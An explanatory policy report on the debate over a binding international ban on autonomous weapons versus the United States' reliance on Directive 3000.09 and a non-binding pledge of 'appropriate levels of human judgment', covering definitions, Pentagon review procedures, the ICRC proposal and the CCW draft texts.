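# Should the United States accept a binding ban on autonomous weapons, or rely on a pledge of human control?

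## What is an autonomous weapon, and what is the dispute about?

An autonomous weapon is one that can select and attack targets by itself once a person has switched it on. Most governments want a treaty that would outlaw some of these weapons and restrict the rest. The United States opposes such a treaty and proposes to rely instead on its own military policy, which promises "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force, and on international rules that would not be legally binding.

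*US will say "no" to global ban on killer robots* (Edwards, 2026), published in Newsweek, reports that the campaign group Stop Killer Robots counts 130 countries in favour of a binding instrument and about a dozen against, including Russia and Israel. In a working paper of November 4, 2026, the United States proposed five more years of expert work towards a non-binding text. Later that month, governments meeting in Geneva agreed to start developing rules but put off deciding whether the rules would be binding.

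### One attack, step by step

Suppose an army wants to destroy enemy tanks somewhere in a valley. Someone or something has to search the valley, detect an object that might be a tank, select it as the target, and engage it, which is the military term for using force against it. A gunner with binoculars does all of this himself, but a machine can take over any of the steps. Few people object to machines that only search and detect. The dispute is about machines that also select and engage targets.

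An autonomous weapon strikes when its sensor readings match a stored description of a type of target, called a "target profile". A commander first chooses the weapon, the area, the hours it will be active and the kind of object it may strike, and an operator switches it on. The sensors then measure things like heat, shape, speed or radar signals, and a match triggers the strike. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the humanitarian organisation that promotes the law of armed conflict, describes this mechanism in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026). It concludes that the user does not know in advance which object the weapon will hit, or exactly when and where, and much of the argument rests on this point. The campaign group Stop Killer Robots defines the weapons in much the same way in *Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2025), as weapons in which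 sensor inputs trigger the force, rather than an immediate human command.

The American definition is close to both. The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), better known as Directive 3000.09, covers any weapon that "once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator". Human Rights Watch (2023) noted that this definition changed the 2012 version's "human operator" to "operator" but was otherwise the same. More changes may follow, because in *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), issued in June, the White House gave the Secretary of War (the administration's title for the defense secretary) 90 days to update the directive.

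None of these definitions mentions artificial intelligence. *Characteristics of Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2017), a paper American officials wrote for the Geneva talks, explains why. It says the law regulates how people use a rocket, whether it burns solid or liquid fuel, and likewise how they use a weapon, whatever kind of algorithm is inside it. It also expects any definition that relies on "levels" of autonomy to go out of date. The ICRC agrees that the technology can be crude, and it treats landmines as unsophisticated autonomous weapons because a mine fires at whatever sets it off. Directive 3000.09 leaves mines out, so two nearly identical definitions can cover different weapons.

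### In, on and out of the loop

Writers on these weapons often describe the human role in terms of a loop of decisions leading to an attack. A person is "in the loop" if the weapon cannot attack until that person chooses or approves the target. A person is "on the loop" if the weapon attacks unless someone stops it. A person is "out of the loop" if the weapon carries on and nobody can intervene, perhaps because the enemy has jammed the radio link.

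Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, a 2026 article on the pending update to the Pentagon's directive, roughly equates "in the loop" with what the directive calls a semi-autonomous weapon, and "on the loop" with an operator-supervised autonomous weapon. A weapon with a supervisor who can shut it off is still autonomous under American policy, because it needs no further input to select targets and fire. The policy also doesn't require a person in the loop. *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington research institute, pointed out that the 2012 directive contained no such requirement and that the phrase appeared nowhere in the department's policy.

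Whether a weapon counts as autonomous depends partly on what "select" means. Under the directive, an operator has selected a target if he has picked out an individual object or a "specific target group", such as one particular formation of tanks. A model of tank is too general to count. So the drones are semi-autonomous if the commander in the valley sends them against a formation that a scout has just spotted, but autonomous if he sends them to find any tank of a certain model. Just Security describes a case in between, in which a brigade launches a swarm at a formation seen 20 minutes earlier and the tanks have scattered to hide by the time the drones arrive. The definition doesn't settle whether the commander's choice still covers each tank that the swarm then hunts down.

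Some homing missiles are also hard to classify. They lock on to a target only after launch, and the Pentagon's directive classes them as semi-autonomous if crews use tactics that make it likely that the seeker will find only the chosen target when it activates. Yet in a 2024 submission to the UN, the United States listed lock-on-after-launch weapons among the systems that "can select and engage targets" and that states have used for decades without legal controversy. The submission thus treats these missiles as an example of long-accepted autonomy, while the directive does not count them as autonomous when crews use those tactics.

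A decision-support system is software that sifts information and proposes targets or actions to a person, who then decides and orders the attack, using any available weapon. AI-assisted targeting systems have been used in Ukraine and the Middle East, and Edwards distinguishes those that help a human operator identify targets from weapons that can select and attack targets without further approval. The ICRC excludes decision-support systems from its definition of autonomous weapons. A related worry is that the person may approve whatever the software proposes. Researchers at the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) recommend that future policy on these systems borrow from the work on autonomous weapons, especially on human oversight and accountability.

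### An old gun and a new drone

The Phalanx is an automatic gun that defends a ship against incoming missiles. Its radar finds the missile and the gun fires at it, faster and more accurately than a human gunner could. The United States says it wrote its definition to describe weapons like the Phalanx and Aegis, a larger naval defence system. A Phalanx shoots at objects that are plainly military, usually over open water, and sailors can halt it.

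The V2U, a Russian drone that appeared in February 2025, is a loitering munition, which flies around until it finds something to dive into. Ukrainian intelligence called it autonomous, and Just Security relays reports that it can use AI to perceive, select and attack a target without an operator, even where jamming has cut the radio. Those claims come from a wartime enemy, so it is uncertain how often the drone really works that way. The idea goes back at least to Israel's Harpy, a weapon from the early 1990s that searched for enemy radars and destroyed them unaided.

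The gun and the drone differ mostly in the setting where they are used. The ICRC finds that armies today typically use autonomous weapons against missiles, radars and warships, in places without civilians, and that almost all of these weapons have a human supervisor who can intervene. Many are also fixed in place. The ICRC worries that loitering munitions, swarms and AI targeting are loosening each of those limits.

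Autonomy also depends on how an army uses a weapon. Anduril, an American defence company, makes a drone called the Altius that can carry out a whole mission by itself. The company has marketed it with an operator on the loop, but its chief executive said in a 2023 interview that the operator makes the final call on each strike. The same aircraft changes category when the procedure changes. An outsider may not be able to tell which procedure was in force, as the case of the Kargu-2, a Turkish drone, suggests. A 2021 UN report described how forces in Libya had used it against retreating fighters without a data link to the operator. Some analysts concluded that it had acted autonomously, which the manufacturer disputes.

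### The rules of war that already apply

Both sides accept that international humanitarian law already covers these weapons. This law governs how wars are fought, and American officials usually call it the law of war. The dispute is about three of its rules.

Distinction means that attackers may aim only at fighters and military objects, never at civilians or soldiers who are wounded or surrendering. The ICRC gives the example of a soldier laying down a rifle to surrender, who might look to a sensor like one about to shoulder a rifle and shoot. Some objects are easier to distinguish than others. A weapon designed to detect the sonar signature of an enemy submarine is unlikely to attack a merchant ship, but one that looks for the utility trucks soldiers have borrowed may well strike similar trucks carrying fleeing civilians.

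Proportionality forbids an attack if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage. Firing a missile at a tank may be lawful on an empty road but unlawful beside a crowded bus. This is hard to judge in advance when the weapon determines the time of the strike, because the user does not yet know where the tank will be.

Precautions in attack are the feasible steps that planners and commanders must take to spare civilians. For example, a commander might wait until a market has closed, or set the weapon to switch off after ten minutes.

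A further duty is to review a new weapon before it is used. In this weapons review, a state's lawyers check whether anyone could use the weapon lawfully at all. They should reject, for example, a weapon whose operators cannot predict what it will hit. Human Rights Watch's *Statement to CCW GGE Consultation on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2026) notes that many states are legally required to conduct these reviews under Article 36 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions. The United States has never ratified that protocol, but a Department of Defense directive requires legal reviews of autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons.

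These duties fall on people, since a weapon cannot obey or break the law. The United States and the ICRC say nearly the same thing on this point, but they disagree about what the person using the weapon must be able to foresee. The ICRC holds that whoever activates the weapon must judge at that moment every strike it could make, across the whole area and time it is active, and that nobody can do this without tight limits on targets, place and duration. The US draft rules let a combatant rely on the machine's selection of targets if he does so in good faith and with due diligence. Whether he has been diligent enough may depend on how well he can expect the weapon to perform, what alternatives he has and how urgent the situation is. This test is more forgiving and leaves more to the judgment of the army that applies it.

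### The forum in Geneva

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons since 2014, chiefly under the 1981 Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW). *Towards Multilateral Policy on Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Blanchard and Goussac, 2025) describes the CCW as a framework treaty. The convention starts from two general rules, against indiscriminate attacks and against weapons that cause unnecessary suffering, and separate protocols apply them to particular weapons. Protocols cover mines and incendiary weapons, for example, and one prohibits blinding lasers. In 2016 the parties set up a Group of Governmental Experts on what they call lethal autonomous weapons systems (LAWS). Since 2024 the group has worked on a "rolling text", a draft it revises from session to session, but it has not said whether the result will be a treaty.

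The convention's 128 parties decide by consensus, so a proposal fails if any of them formally objects. On September 4, 2026, Olivia Le Poidevin of Reuters reported that diplomats doubted the experts' text would pass because the United States and Russia opposed it, even though it was non-binding. Anna Hehir of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a treaty, complains that a handful of governments can "hold the future hostage". The United States supports the consensus procedure, arguing that rules made without all the interested states, or without consensus, would split the world into rival approaches.

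### Three questions in one

Blanchard and Goussac interviewed diplomats from every UN regional group and found that they weigh many considerations they seldom discuss in public. The debate involves at least three questions, though this lack of public discussion can make it look like a single choice for or against a treaty. Answering one question does not settle the others.

One question is whether a human must decide on each attack. Few of the main proposals require this. The American standard does not, and neither does the treaty that the ICRC wants, which would still let a ship's gun fire at missiles under supervision. Many treaty supporters ask for "meaningful human control", which is stricter than the American standard, but a person might meet it by limiting the weapon beforehand.

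Whether the rule should be binding is a separate question from what it should require. A treaty creates legal duties for the states that join it, but a government can rewrite its own policy or abandon a political declaration without breaking the law. The United States could promise a human decision before every strike and still refuse to put the promise in a treaty, or it could join a treaty that required much less.

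Both sides have backed a two-tier approach, which prohibits some autonomous weapons outright and regulates the others, so they are closer than the phrase "killer robot ban" suggests. Blanchard and Goussac point out that this structure suits both a text that restates existing law and one that makes new law. The draft that the United States wrote with Australia, Canada, Japan, Poland, South Korea and the United Kingdom restates existing law. It would rule out autonomous weapons designed to target civilians, which the law of war already forbids. The ICRC wants new law and a longer list of prohibitions, covering all autonomous weapons that target people, including soldiers, and all those whose effects their users cannot sufficiently understand, predict or explain.

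## What has the United States pledged about human control?

The United States' promises about its own conduct are mainly in Directive 3000.09, which governs how its armed forces develop, buy, test and use weapons with autonomous functions. It has also launched a political declaration on military AI and made several statements about keeping people in charge of nuclear weapons. The draft rules that it and its allies put forward in Geneva are a proposal to other governments rather than a pledge.

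The details below come from the directive's January 25, 2023 version. The White House memorandum that ordered an update also requires a review every year. Previously, the Pentagon had to reissue, update or cancel its directives only once every ten years.

### Judgment about the use of force

The directive requires designers of autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons to leave room for "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The Congressional Research Service (2026), which advises Congress, explains the standard as human involvement in deciding how, when, where and why to employ the weapon. Someone must assess the surroundings and decide to deploy it, but the weapon can then operate by itself, without anyone approving each shot. For example, a commander who sends drones to destroy any tank of a certain model exercises judgment by choosing the valley, the hours and the model,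 even if no one looks at a particular tank before a drone hits it.

This requirement applies to the weapon's design. A separate rule requires the people who authorise or operate the weapon to take "appropriate care" and to obey the law of war, treaties, safety rules and their rules of engagement (the orders on when troops may fire). The armed services must also certify that operators are trained to exercise the required judgment.

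The directive does not define "appropriate". The Arms Control Association noted that the 2023 revision still left the phrase unexplained, and Human Rights Watch called this a missed opportunity. The vagueness is deliberate, as the United States described "appropriate" in its 2024 submission to the UN as a flexible term because the right amount of human judgment differs between weapons, kinds of warfare and even functions of one weapon. It cited the Phalanx gun as a case where less human involvement may be better, and expected more such cases as autonomous functions improve. The human role can therefore shrink without any change in the directive's wording. An outsider would also struggle to prove that a weapon falls short, since the officials who approve it decide what level is appropriate.

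CNAS (2023), a Washington research institute, pointed out that the Pentagon left the phrase unchanged in the 2023 revision. CNAS said a change would have been very significant because American diplomats had made the phrase a centrepiece of their position at the UN.

The directive does not ban any class of weapon. Michael Horowitz, the Pentagon official who presented the 2023 version, told reporters so and called the revision "not a major policy change", according to Breaking Defense (2023), a trade news site. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) still corrects news reports that US policy prohibits lethal autonomous weapons. A former official whose office rewrote the directive recalled in War on the Rocks, an online defence journal, that many people inside the Pentagon had made the same mistake about the 2012 version. The directive permits even a weapon that targets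 people without human supervision, provided it is lawful and passes the review.

### A new weapon, from laboratory to battlefield

Suppose the Army wants a drone that circles over enemy territory for six hours without a radio link and dives into any rocket launcher of a certain model. The early work would face few obstacles because the directive does not cover the science and technology phase. Breaking Defense explained after Horowitz's briefing that this phase includes laboratory work, pre-prototypes and field experiments.

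The first real checkpoint comes before "formal development", which for smaller programmes starts after the preliminary design review. The Army must establish whether the drone needs approval from senior officials. The Department of Defense exempts four kinds of weapon:

- semi-autonomous weapons that have no autonomous mode;
- supervised autonomous weapons that defend bases, ships or vehicles with people aboard against sudden or massed attacks, and fire only at objects (the Phalanx belongs here);
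- supervised autonomous weapons that protect deployed uncrewed vehicles or vessels, and again fire only at objects;
- autonomous weapons that apply only non-lethal, non-kinetic force, and only to objects.

None of these exemptions applies to an autonomous weapon that targets people. Such a weapon needs senior approval unless an earlier approval already covers it.

The Army's drone fits none of the exemptions, since it picks out launchers by itself, is meant for attack and has no supervisor. It therefore needs approval from the Under Secretary of Defense for Policy, the Under Secretary for Research and Engineering, and the Vice Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the country's second-highest military officer. A working group of lawyers, testing specialists and military planners supports the three officials.

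These three officials check the design against seven criteria. Commanders must be able to exercise appropriate judgment when they plan and use the drone. It must finish its attacks within the time and area they intend, or else stop or request instructions from an operator. This drone cannot request instructions, so its designers would have to make it end the attack on its own, perhaps by crashing deliberately when the six hours are over. The design must account for risks to anything that is not a target, such as a fuel truck that resembles a launcher, and it must make failures and tampering unlikely. The Army also needs a plan for testing, a preliminary legal review and, if the drone uses AI, a plan for following the department's AI principles.

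Testers then try the drone in realistic conditions against an opponent who adapts, for example by putting out decoys. They look for behaviour that nobody anticipated, and they must show that engineers can reprogram the drone quickly if something goes wrong. The directive requires designers to "minimize" failures, which it defines as reducing unintended attacks to "acceptable levels" while still meeting the mission's objectives. It sets no numerical limit. Meanwhile, lawyers complete a full review of whether the drone is consistent with domestic and international law.

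The drone must pass a second senior review before fielding. The policy chief and the vice chairman must approve again, but the Under Secretary for Acquisition and Sustainment replaces the research chief. The officials can no longer rely on plans. They must verify that tests have demonstrated what the Army promised, that operators have adequate training and controls they can understand, and that someone is monitoring for changes on the battlefield that could cause failures. Fielding means any operational use, even of a prototype, so the Army cannot avoid this review by calling the drone an experiment.

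The approval covers only the drone that the officials reviewed. If the Army later changes the drone's algorithms, targets or environment substantially enough to fall outside the original approval, the drone must go through both reviews again. The directive does not specify how much change is substantial, which leaves a lot to judgment when a weapon's software changes often.

In cases of "urgent military need", any of the four reviewing officials can ask the Deputy Secretary of Defense for a waiver. The waiver appears to remove only the two senior reviews, because the waiver clause does not mention the parts of the directive that contain the rules on testing and legal review. The clause sets no time limit and does not define urgency.

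It is hard to tell how strict these requirements are in practice. DefenseScoop's *Senator questions Pentagon’s plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026) reports that the department has said little about how it applies the directive and to which weapons. Eisner (2026), in *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows*, described an October report by the Government Accountability Office, which investigates federal agencies for Congress. Officials had acknowledged that AI projects, including weapons, do not always adhere closely to the department's related AI guidelines. That doesn't show that any weapon skipped a senior review, but it does suggest that practice can fall short of written requirements.

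The directive also applies only to the Defense Department. The Harvard Law School International Human Rights Clinic noted that the directive does not cover the CIA, which has been active in armed drone operations abroad, and that no government-wide policy governs autonomous weapons in policing or border control.

### Why "judgment" and not "control"

American policies avoid the phrase "meaningful human control", which treaty supporters use. In its 2024 submission, the United States argued that a person can control a weapon without exercising judgment. An operator might command every function of a system but approve by reflex every strike it recommends. The United States also argued that automation can improve judgment by taking over basic tasks, which gives the operator time to understand the wider situation.

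The submission's other example is an Air Force system that prevents crashes. When a jet is about to hit the ground, the system takes control from the pilot, pulls the aircraft up and hands control back. The pilot has less control for a few seconds but gets the result he wants. American officials think weapons should likewise carry out the intentions of the people who use them. They therefore want to prevent an "unintended engagement", an attack that hits someone or something the commander did not mean to strike, or that causes unacceptable harm to bystanders.

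The button example is a good argument against treating every human approval as control, but a weaker one against *meaningful* control, because treaty supporters add that word partly to exclude operators who approve by reflex. The comparison with the jet is also limited, because engineers can safely assume that a pilot does not want to hit the ground, but they cannot know in advance whether a commander would want to strike a particular truck on a particular road.

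"Judgment" and "control" differ most clearly for a weapon like the Army's drone. Its commander may have judged carefully before the launch, which could satisfy the American standard. After the launch he can do nothing, so any control he has must come from the limits that he and the designers set beforehand. The United States does accept the word "control" in some shared texts. In its submission, it quotes a 2023 report by the Geneva experts, which found that control over weapons is needed to uphold the law, and adds that software and autonomous functions can supply this control. Most people who demand human control would probably not count control supplied this way.

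### The 2023 declaration

The Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy takes the American approach to other governments. The United States launched it in February 2023 at a summit in The Hague and issued a revised text that November. It covers every military use of AI, from logistics to weapons, and is not legally binding. The revised text has ten measures. Endorsing states should:

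1. have their armed forces adopt and apply principles for responsible AI;
2. take steps, such as legal reviews, to keep their use of AI within international law;
3. have senior officials oversee high-consequence uses, including weapons;
4. minimise unintended bias;
5. ensure that personnel take appropriate care;
6. use methods, data and documentation that their own defence staff can understand and audit;
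7. train users to know a system's limits and not to trust it too readily;
8. give each system explicit, well-defined uses;
9. test systems rigorously throughout their lives;
10. build in safeguards against failure, such as a way to deactivate a system that misbehaves.

Much of this resembles Directive 3000.09, but without the directive's named officials and two reviews. The November text, for which the United States gathered support, also dropped two parts of the February version. One was a commitment to human control of decisions about nuclear weapons. The other was the best-known US standard, "appropriate levels of human judgment", which had explained what "appropriate care" included.

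The United States told the UN that more than 50 states had endorsed the declaration by May 2024. These states included many American allies, such as the United Kingdom, Japan and South Korea, but not China or Russia. Endorsing governments can meet to share practices and technical help, and the declaration asks them to publish information about how they carry it out. Its standing under the Trump administration is unclear. The White House memorandum of June 2026, which set new policy for AI in the military and the intelligence agencies, neither reaffirms the declaration nor withdraws from it.

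### Nuclear weapons

American officials are much less wary of the word "control" when they discuss nuclear war. The 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, the Biden administration's statement of nuclear policy, promised to keep a human "in the loop" for all actions critical to informing and executing a president's decision to start or end the use of nuclear weapons. The Pentagon declines to make such a strict promise about other weapons.

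At a meeting in Lima in November 2024, President Biden and President Xi Jinping of China affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. This understanding is narrower than the American policy in the posture review, which also covers actions that inform the decision. Those would include at least some of the work of warning a president about an attack. The understanding is also only a statement by two leaders, with no way to check whether either side keeps to it.

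One written version of the American rule is no longer in force. In October 2024, the Biden administration issued guidance under National Security Memorandum 25 that prohibited federal agencies from using AI to take humans out of the loop in nuclear decisions. The White House rescinded that memorandum "and associated guidance" in June 2026. The public text of its replacement does not mention nuclear weapons, though it provides for a classified annex. The rescission did not by itself cancel the posture review or the understanding with China.

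### Do the definitions still fit?

The order to update the directive set off a debate about what it should cover. *Defining Autonomy*, a paper by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), argues that the term "autonomous weapon" should no longer apply only to the drone or missile. Software now combines sensor feeds, selects targets and decides when to strike. CSIS calls this the AI-enabled "kill chain" and wants the definition to treat it as a weapon system in its own right.

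CSIS's proposal would fill a gap in the 2023 directive, which covers target-finding functions only when they are part of a weapon system. A program that sends suggested targets to many different guns and aircraft could therefore fall outside the directive. Under the proposal, the program would have to meet the directive's requirements on testing and human judgment. It might still not need senior review, because if an operator makes the final selection, the program would presumably count as a semi-autonomous weapon, and those are exempt.

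Just Security is more cautious, arguing that the definitions need an update rather than an overhaul. One weakness it identifies, which the Altius drone illustrates, is that procedure alone can change a weapon's category. This affects the review process because a weapon with an autonomous mode needs senior approval even if its users normally leave that mode off. Whether officials require that approval can therefore depend on whether they judge the weapon by what it can do or by how the service says it will use it.

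The White House has given the Pentagon two aims that may conflict. It wants the armed forces to adopt AI faster and with fewer barriers, but it also requires their AI to be "controllable", which it defines as the ability to monitor a system's operation and outcomes and take corrective action as needed. Read literally, this requirement is stricter than the 2023 directive and would be hard for a drone with no radio link to meet.

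Senator Ruben Gallego (2026), an Arizona Democrat and former Marine, worried about the speed. A week after the order, he wrote to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth to ask what would protect troops and allies if the revision shortened testing or curtailed human judgment. According to DefenseScoop, he warned of friendly fire and civilian deaths. He also warned that an enemy might trick a hastily fielded weapon into hitting the wrong people, so that the country hosting American forces would restrict their bases or close its airspace to them.

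## What would a treaty prohibit, and what would it allow?

Most supporters of a treaty want a two-tier approach, which would outlaw some autonomous weapons and let armies use the others within limits. Few governments propose to ban all autonomy in weapons. Brazil endorsed the two-tier approach on August 31, 2026, on behalf of 39 parties to the CCW, including France, Germany, Mexico and Pakistan, according to the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), a machine-made transcript of the Geneva talks. Algeria, speaking for the African parties, also backed a mix of prohibitions and restrictions, but said the rules should not stop states from lawfully developing the weapons they need for their defence.

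A treaty on this model could be mild or severe, depending on which weapons negotiators put in the prohibited tier.

### The Red Cross proposal

The ICRC would prohibit unpredictable autonomous weapons, such as a drone whose software keeps learning after launch and may then strike things it never struck in testing.

The treaty would also prohibit anti-personnel autonomous weapons. The ICRC's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) proposes that this ban cover any weapon "triggered by the presence, proximity or contact of one or more persons" and any weapon whose target profile represents people in some other way. The quoted wording closely follows the definition of a mine in the 1997 treaty against anti-personnel mines.

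Whether the ban covers a weapon depends on what the weapon searches for, rather than who dies. A drone that searches for tanks falls outside the ban, although it will kill the crew of any tank it hits. The ban does cover a drone that searches for the heat and shape of a human body, even if everyone in the area is a soldier. Because the wording applies to weapons "designed or used" in this way, an army could not load an anti-tank drone with the profile of a person.

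The ICRC gives three practical reasons for the ban. It doubts that such weapons could be used in realistic combat without a significant risk of unlawful attacks, including on soldiers who are wounded or surrendering. It expects police forces to acquire them too, although human rights law allows the police to use force only as a last resort. It also fears that armed groups and criminals would get them. Better sensors could weaken the argument about surrendering soldiers, but they would not prevent police use or proliferation, and might make both more likely.

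Armies could use all other autonomous weapons, subject to limits on the type of target and on the duration, area and scale of the operation. The ICRC would also bar these weapons from places where civilians are present and require supervisors who can intervene and switch them off. It doesn't quantify these limits, so negotiators or commanders would have to decide, for example, how long an operation could last.

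The ICRC would allow autonomous weapons to attack only "military objectives by nature", such as missiles, tanks, military radars and warships. Other objects are lawful targets only because of their current use, intended use or location. The ICRC's example is a civilian bus that carries soldiers and then goes back to carrying civilians. A weapon activated while soldiers are on the bus might strike when civilians are on it. A tank is much less likely to stop being a military objective before the weapon strikes.

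### What the campaigners add

Human Rights Watch and Stop Killer Robots also want to ban autonomous weapons that target people. Their other main prohibition is based on human control, while the ICRC's is based on whether the user can foresee the weapon's effects. Human Rights Watch asked the experts to outlaw systems that "inherently lack meaningful human control".

These tests overlap, since people cannot control what they cannot foresee, but some weapons could pass one and fail the other. Suppose testers can predict very well how a swarm of drones will behave, but nobody can redirect or recall it after launch. The ICRC would probably put the swarm in the regulated tier, where it might fail the requirement for supervision. Human Rights Watch might want to prohibit it altogether, unless the limits its users set before launch were tight enough to count as control.

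The campaigners also care a lot about how a treaty defines autonomous weapons, because neither tier would cover a weapon outside the definition. Stop Killer Robots (2025) urged governments to define the weapons broadly and write the prohibitions and duties within that scope. Human Rights Watch would delete the word "lethal" from the weapons' name.

Some governments would go at least as far. Sri Lanka called in August for an unconditional ban on anti-personnel autonomous weapons. The Holy See asked for the same ban and a second ban on autonomous weapons whose use "can be expected to cause incidental loss of civilian life". Existing law permits such losses if they are not excessive, so the Holy See would hold autonomous weapons to a stricter rule than bombs or artillery.

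### What does "meaningful human control" mean?

The British group Article 36, named after the treaty provision on weapons reviews, introduced the phrase "meaningful human control" in 2013. It wanted governments to accept a duty to keep every individual attack under such control. In a 2016 paper for the group, Heather Roff and Richard Moyes started from two premises that few people would reject. The first was that a machine should not apply force without any human control. The second was that someone who presses a "fire" button whenever a computer prompts him, with no real awareness of the situation, does not have meaningful control.

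Roff and Moyes then set out what control requires: predictable, reliable and transparent technology, accurate information for the user, an opportunity to act in time, and a system for holding people accountable. In its *Statement on Box V* (2026), the Stop Killer Robots campaign described users' "functional understanding" of a system as a key component of meaningful human control.

The philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven offered a more exact account in 2018. They drew on a theory of moral responsibility in which people control an action if it comes from a process that responds to reasons and is their own. They adapted this into two conditions for machines:

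- **Tracking:** the system must respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and deploy it, and to the facts that bear on those reasons.
- **Tracing:** it must be possible to trace what the system does back to at least one person, among its designers or users, who understands what it can do and accepts that others may rightly hold them responsible for its effects.

Suppose a commander sends a drone to destroy tanks but would not want it to fire if a crowded bus were next to one. If the drone cannot detect the bus, it does not track the commander's reasons, and he lacks meaningful control even though he ordered the attack. A drone that reliably breaks off when it detects a bus does better on tracking, even if nobody is watching. It could still fail on tracing. Perhaps only the programmers understand how the drone recognises buses, and they don't regard themselves as answerable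 for any particular strike, while the commander is answerable but doesn't understand how the drone works.

This account doesn't require a person in the loop. It could even favour more automation if a machine responded to the commander's reasons better than a tired operator would. Some supporters of a treaty might find that awkward. The account would also be hard to apply as law, because a court or weapons inspector would need a way to test whether a machine responds to the right reasons in unforeseen situations.

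Critics usually complain that "meaningful human control" is vague, and American diplomats have objected that governments interpret "human control" in different ways. Michael Horowitz, who later presented the Pentagon's revised directive, and Paul Scharre warned in 2015 of a related problem, which is defining the phrase so strictly that soldiers have rarely, if ever, had such control in war. For instance, an artillery crew firing over a hill often cannot see who is standing where the shell will land.

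Defenders of the phrase reply that law often relies on open standards. Courts ask what a "reasonable" person would have done. The law of war requires "feasible" precautions and forbids "excessive" harm to civilians, and no treaty quantifies either. The American standard is hardly more precise, since the directive leaves "appropriate" undefined.

The legal use of "reasonable" is good evidence that a vague phrase can be law, though weaker evidence that such a phrase would work in a weapons treaty. Judges have defined "reasonable" over a very large number of cases, but they seldom hear cases about how an army chose its targets. A treaty would probably have to list specific measures as well, and the experts in Geneva have tried to write such a list.

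### The draft of December 2025

The Group of Governmental Experts (GGE) worked from a text drafted by its chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch. The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), dated December 18, has five parts, which the delegates call boxes. The consensus behind it was provisional, because the experts had agreed that no part was final until the whole text was.

Box I describes a LAWS as one or more weapons joined to other technology, so that the whole can identify, select and engage a target without an operator intervening in those tasks. Human Rights Watch worried that the word "identify" could narrow the scope. A government might argue, for example, that its operators had already identified the targets by programming in a description of them. The draft tries to prevent this by specifying that a system still counts if an operator sets the target's parameters. A system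 also counts if people use it only to damage objects, so the word "lethal" has little meaning.

Box II restates existing law, including the principle that legal obligations fall on people and states, and never on machines.

The prohibitions are in Box III, which would forbid attacks on civilians and the use of LAWS that cause unnecessary suffering, are inherently indiscriminate or are otherwise incapable of lawful use. It would also forbid the use of LAWS if their effects "cannot be anticipated and limited" as the law of war requires in the circumstances. This rule resembles the ICRC's ban on unpredictable weapons, but the ICRC describes it as a way of applying the existing ban on indiscriminate attacks. Human Rights Watch complained that these paragraphs largely repeat what the law already forbids.

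The December draft has no ban on weapons that target people, and no ban on weapons without human control. An earlier version, from November 2024, did include the second of these. Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems* lists a prohibition in that version on using LAWS "that operate without context-appropriate human control and judgement". By December 2025 the text merely described such judgement and control as "needed", and said that states "should" ensure it through measures that include these:

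- a responsible chain of command, in which a human assesses the legal obligations and people have due regard for ethics;
- limits on the types of target, the duration, the area and the number of attacks, so that those responsible can anticipate and control the effects;
- safeguards to stop the weapon from significantly changing its own mission parameters, for example by learning during the mission, unless a human intervenes;
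- a way to deactivate the weapon in time, or a mechanism by which it destroys or disables itself;
- a defined perimeter, and a restriction to "military objects".

Much of this resembles the ICRC's regulated tier. The phrase "context-appropriate" leaves open when people must exercise control. Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 3* describes an earlier consultation at which In den Bosch asked governments whether the law always requires direct control or oversight while a weapon selects and engages a target, or whether people can sometimes exercise control indirectly, for instance beforehand. The listed measures fit indirect control better, because none requires anyone to approve a particular target. Even the Army's hypothetical six-hour drone might comply if its users kept the area and the target list narrow and it destroyed itself at the end.

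Under Box III, states were also not to make, acquire, stockpile or transfer LAWS that cannot be used lawfully, but they could keep a few for training and for developing countermeasures. Acheson (2026) reports in *CCW Report, Vol. 14, No. 1* that the chair took this exception from the treaty banning cluster munitions. One participant objected that he had left out the reporting duties that accompany the exception in that treaty.

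Box IV covers the whole life of a weapon and recommends legal reviews, realistic testing, training and measures against automation bias, which is the tendency to trust a machine's output too readily. It also recommends that states review any modification that significantly affects how the weapon finds and attacks targets. The Pentagon's directive already requires most of this. Acheson reports that some participants wanted these measures to be obligations instead of recommendations.

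Box V, on responsibility, would require states to have effective ways to investigate possible violations of the law of war. It also recommends controls that operators can understand.

### What changed by September 2026

In den Bosch revised the text several times in 2026. By July he had restored a requirement that LAWS be predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable. Human Rights Watch had regretted its absence from the December version. But the July draft no longer limited the weapons' targets to military objects. The ICRC had understood that limit to mean military objectives by nature, and it asked the experts to restore it.

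Delegations also disagreed over how to describe the human role. In March the United States refused the term "human control" and proposed "good faith human judgement and care" instead, according to Varella (2026), in *CCW Report, Vol. 14, No. 2*. That wording would have brought the text close to Directive 3000.09, which uses both "judgment" and "care". Many delegations rejected the phrase as too weak to protect civilians or uphold the law.

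Later drafts referred to "control and human judgment". The United Kingdom favoured this word order, arguing that only humans exercise judgment, while states control their weapons through various measures. Human Rights Watch asked delegates to attach "human" to both words in its statement to the final session, *Convention on Conventional Weapons Group of Governmental Experts on Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2026). The British order makes it easier to argue that a boundary in the weapon's software counts as control, even if no person is exercising control at the time.

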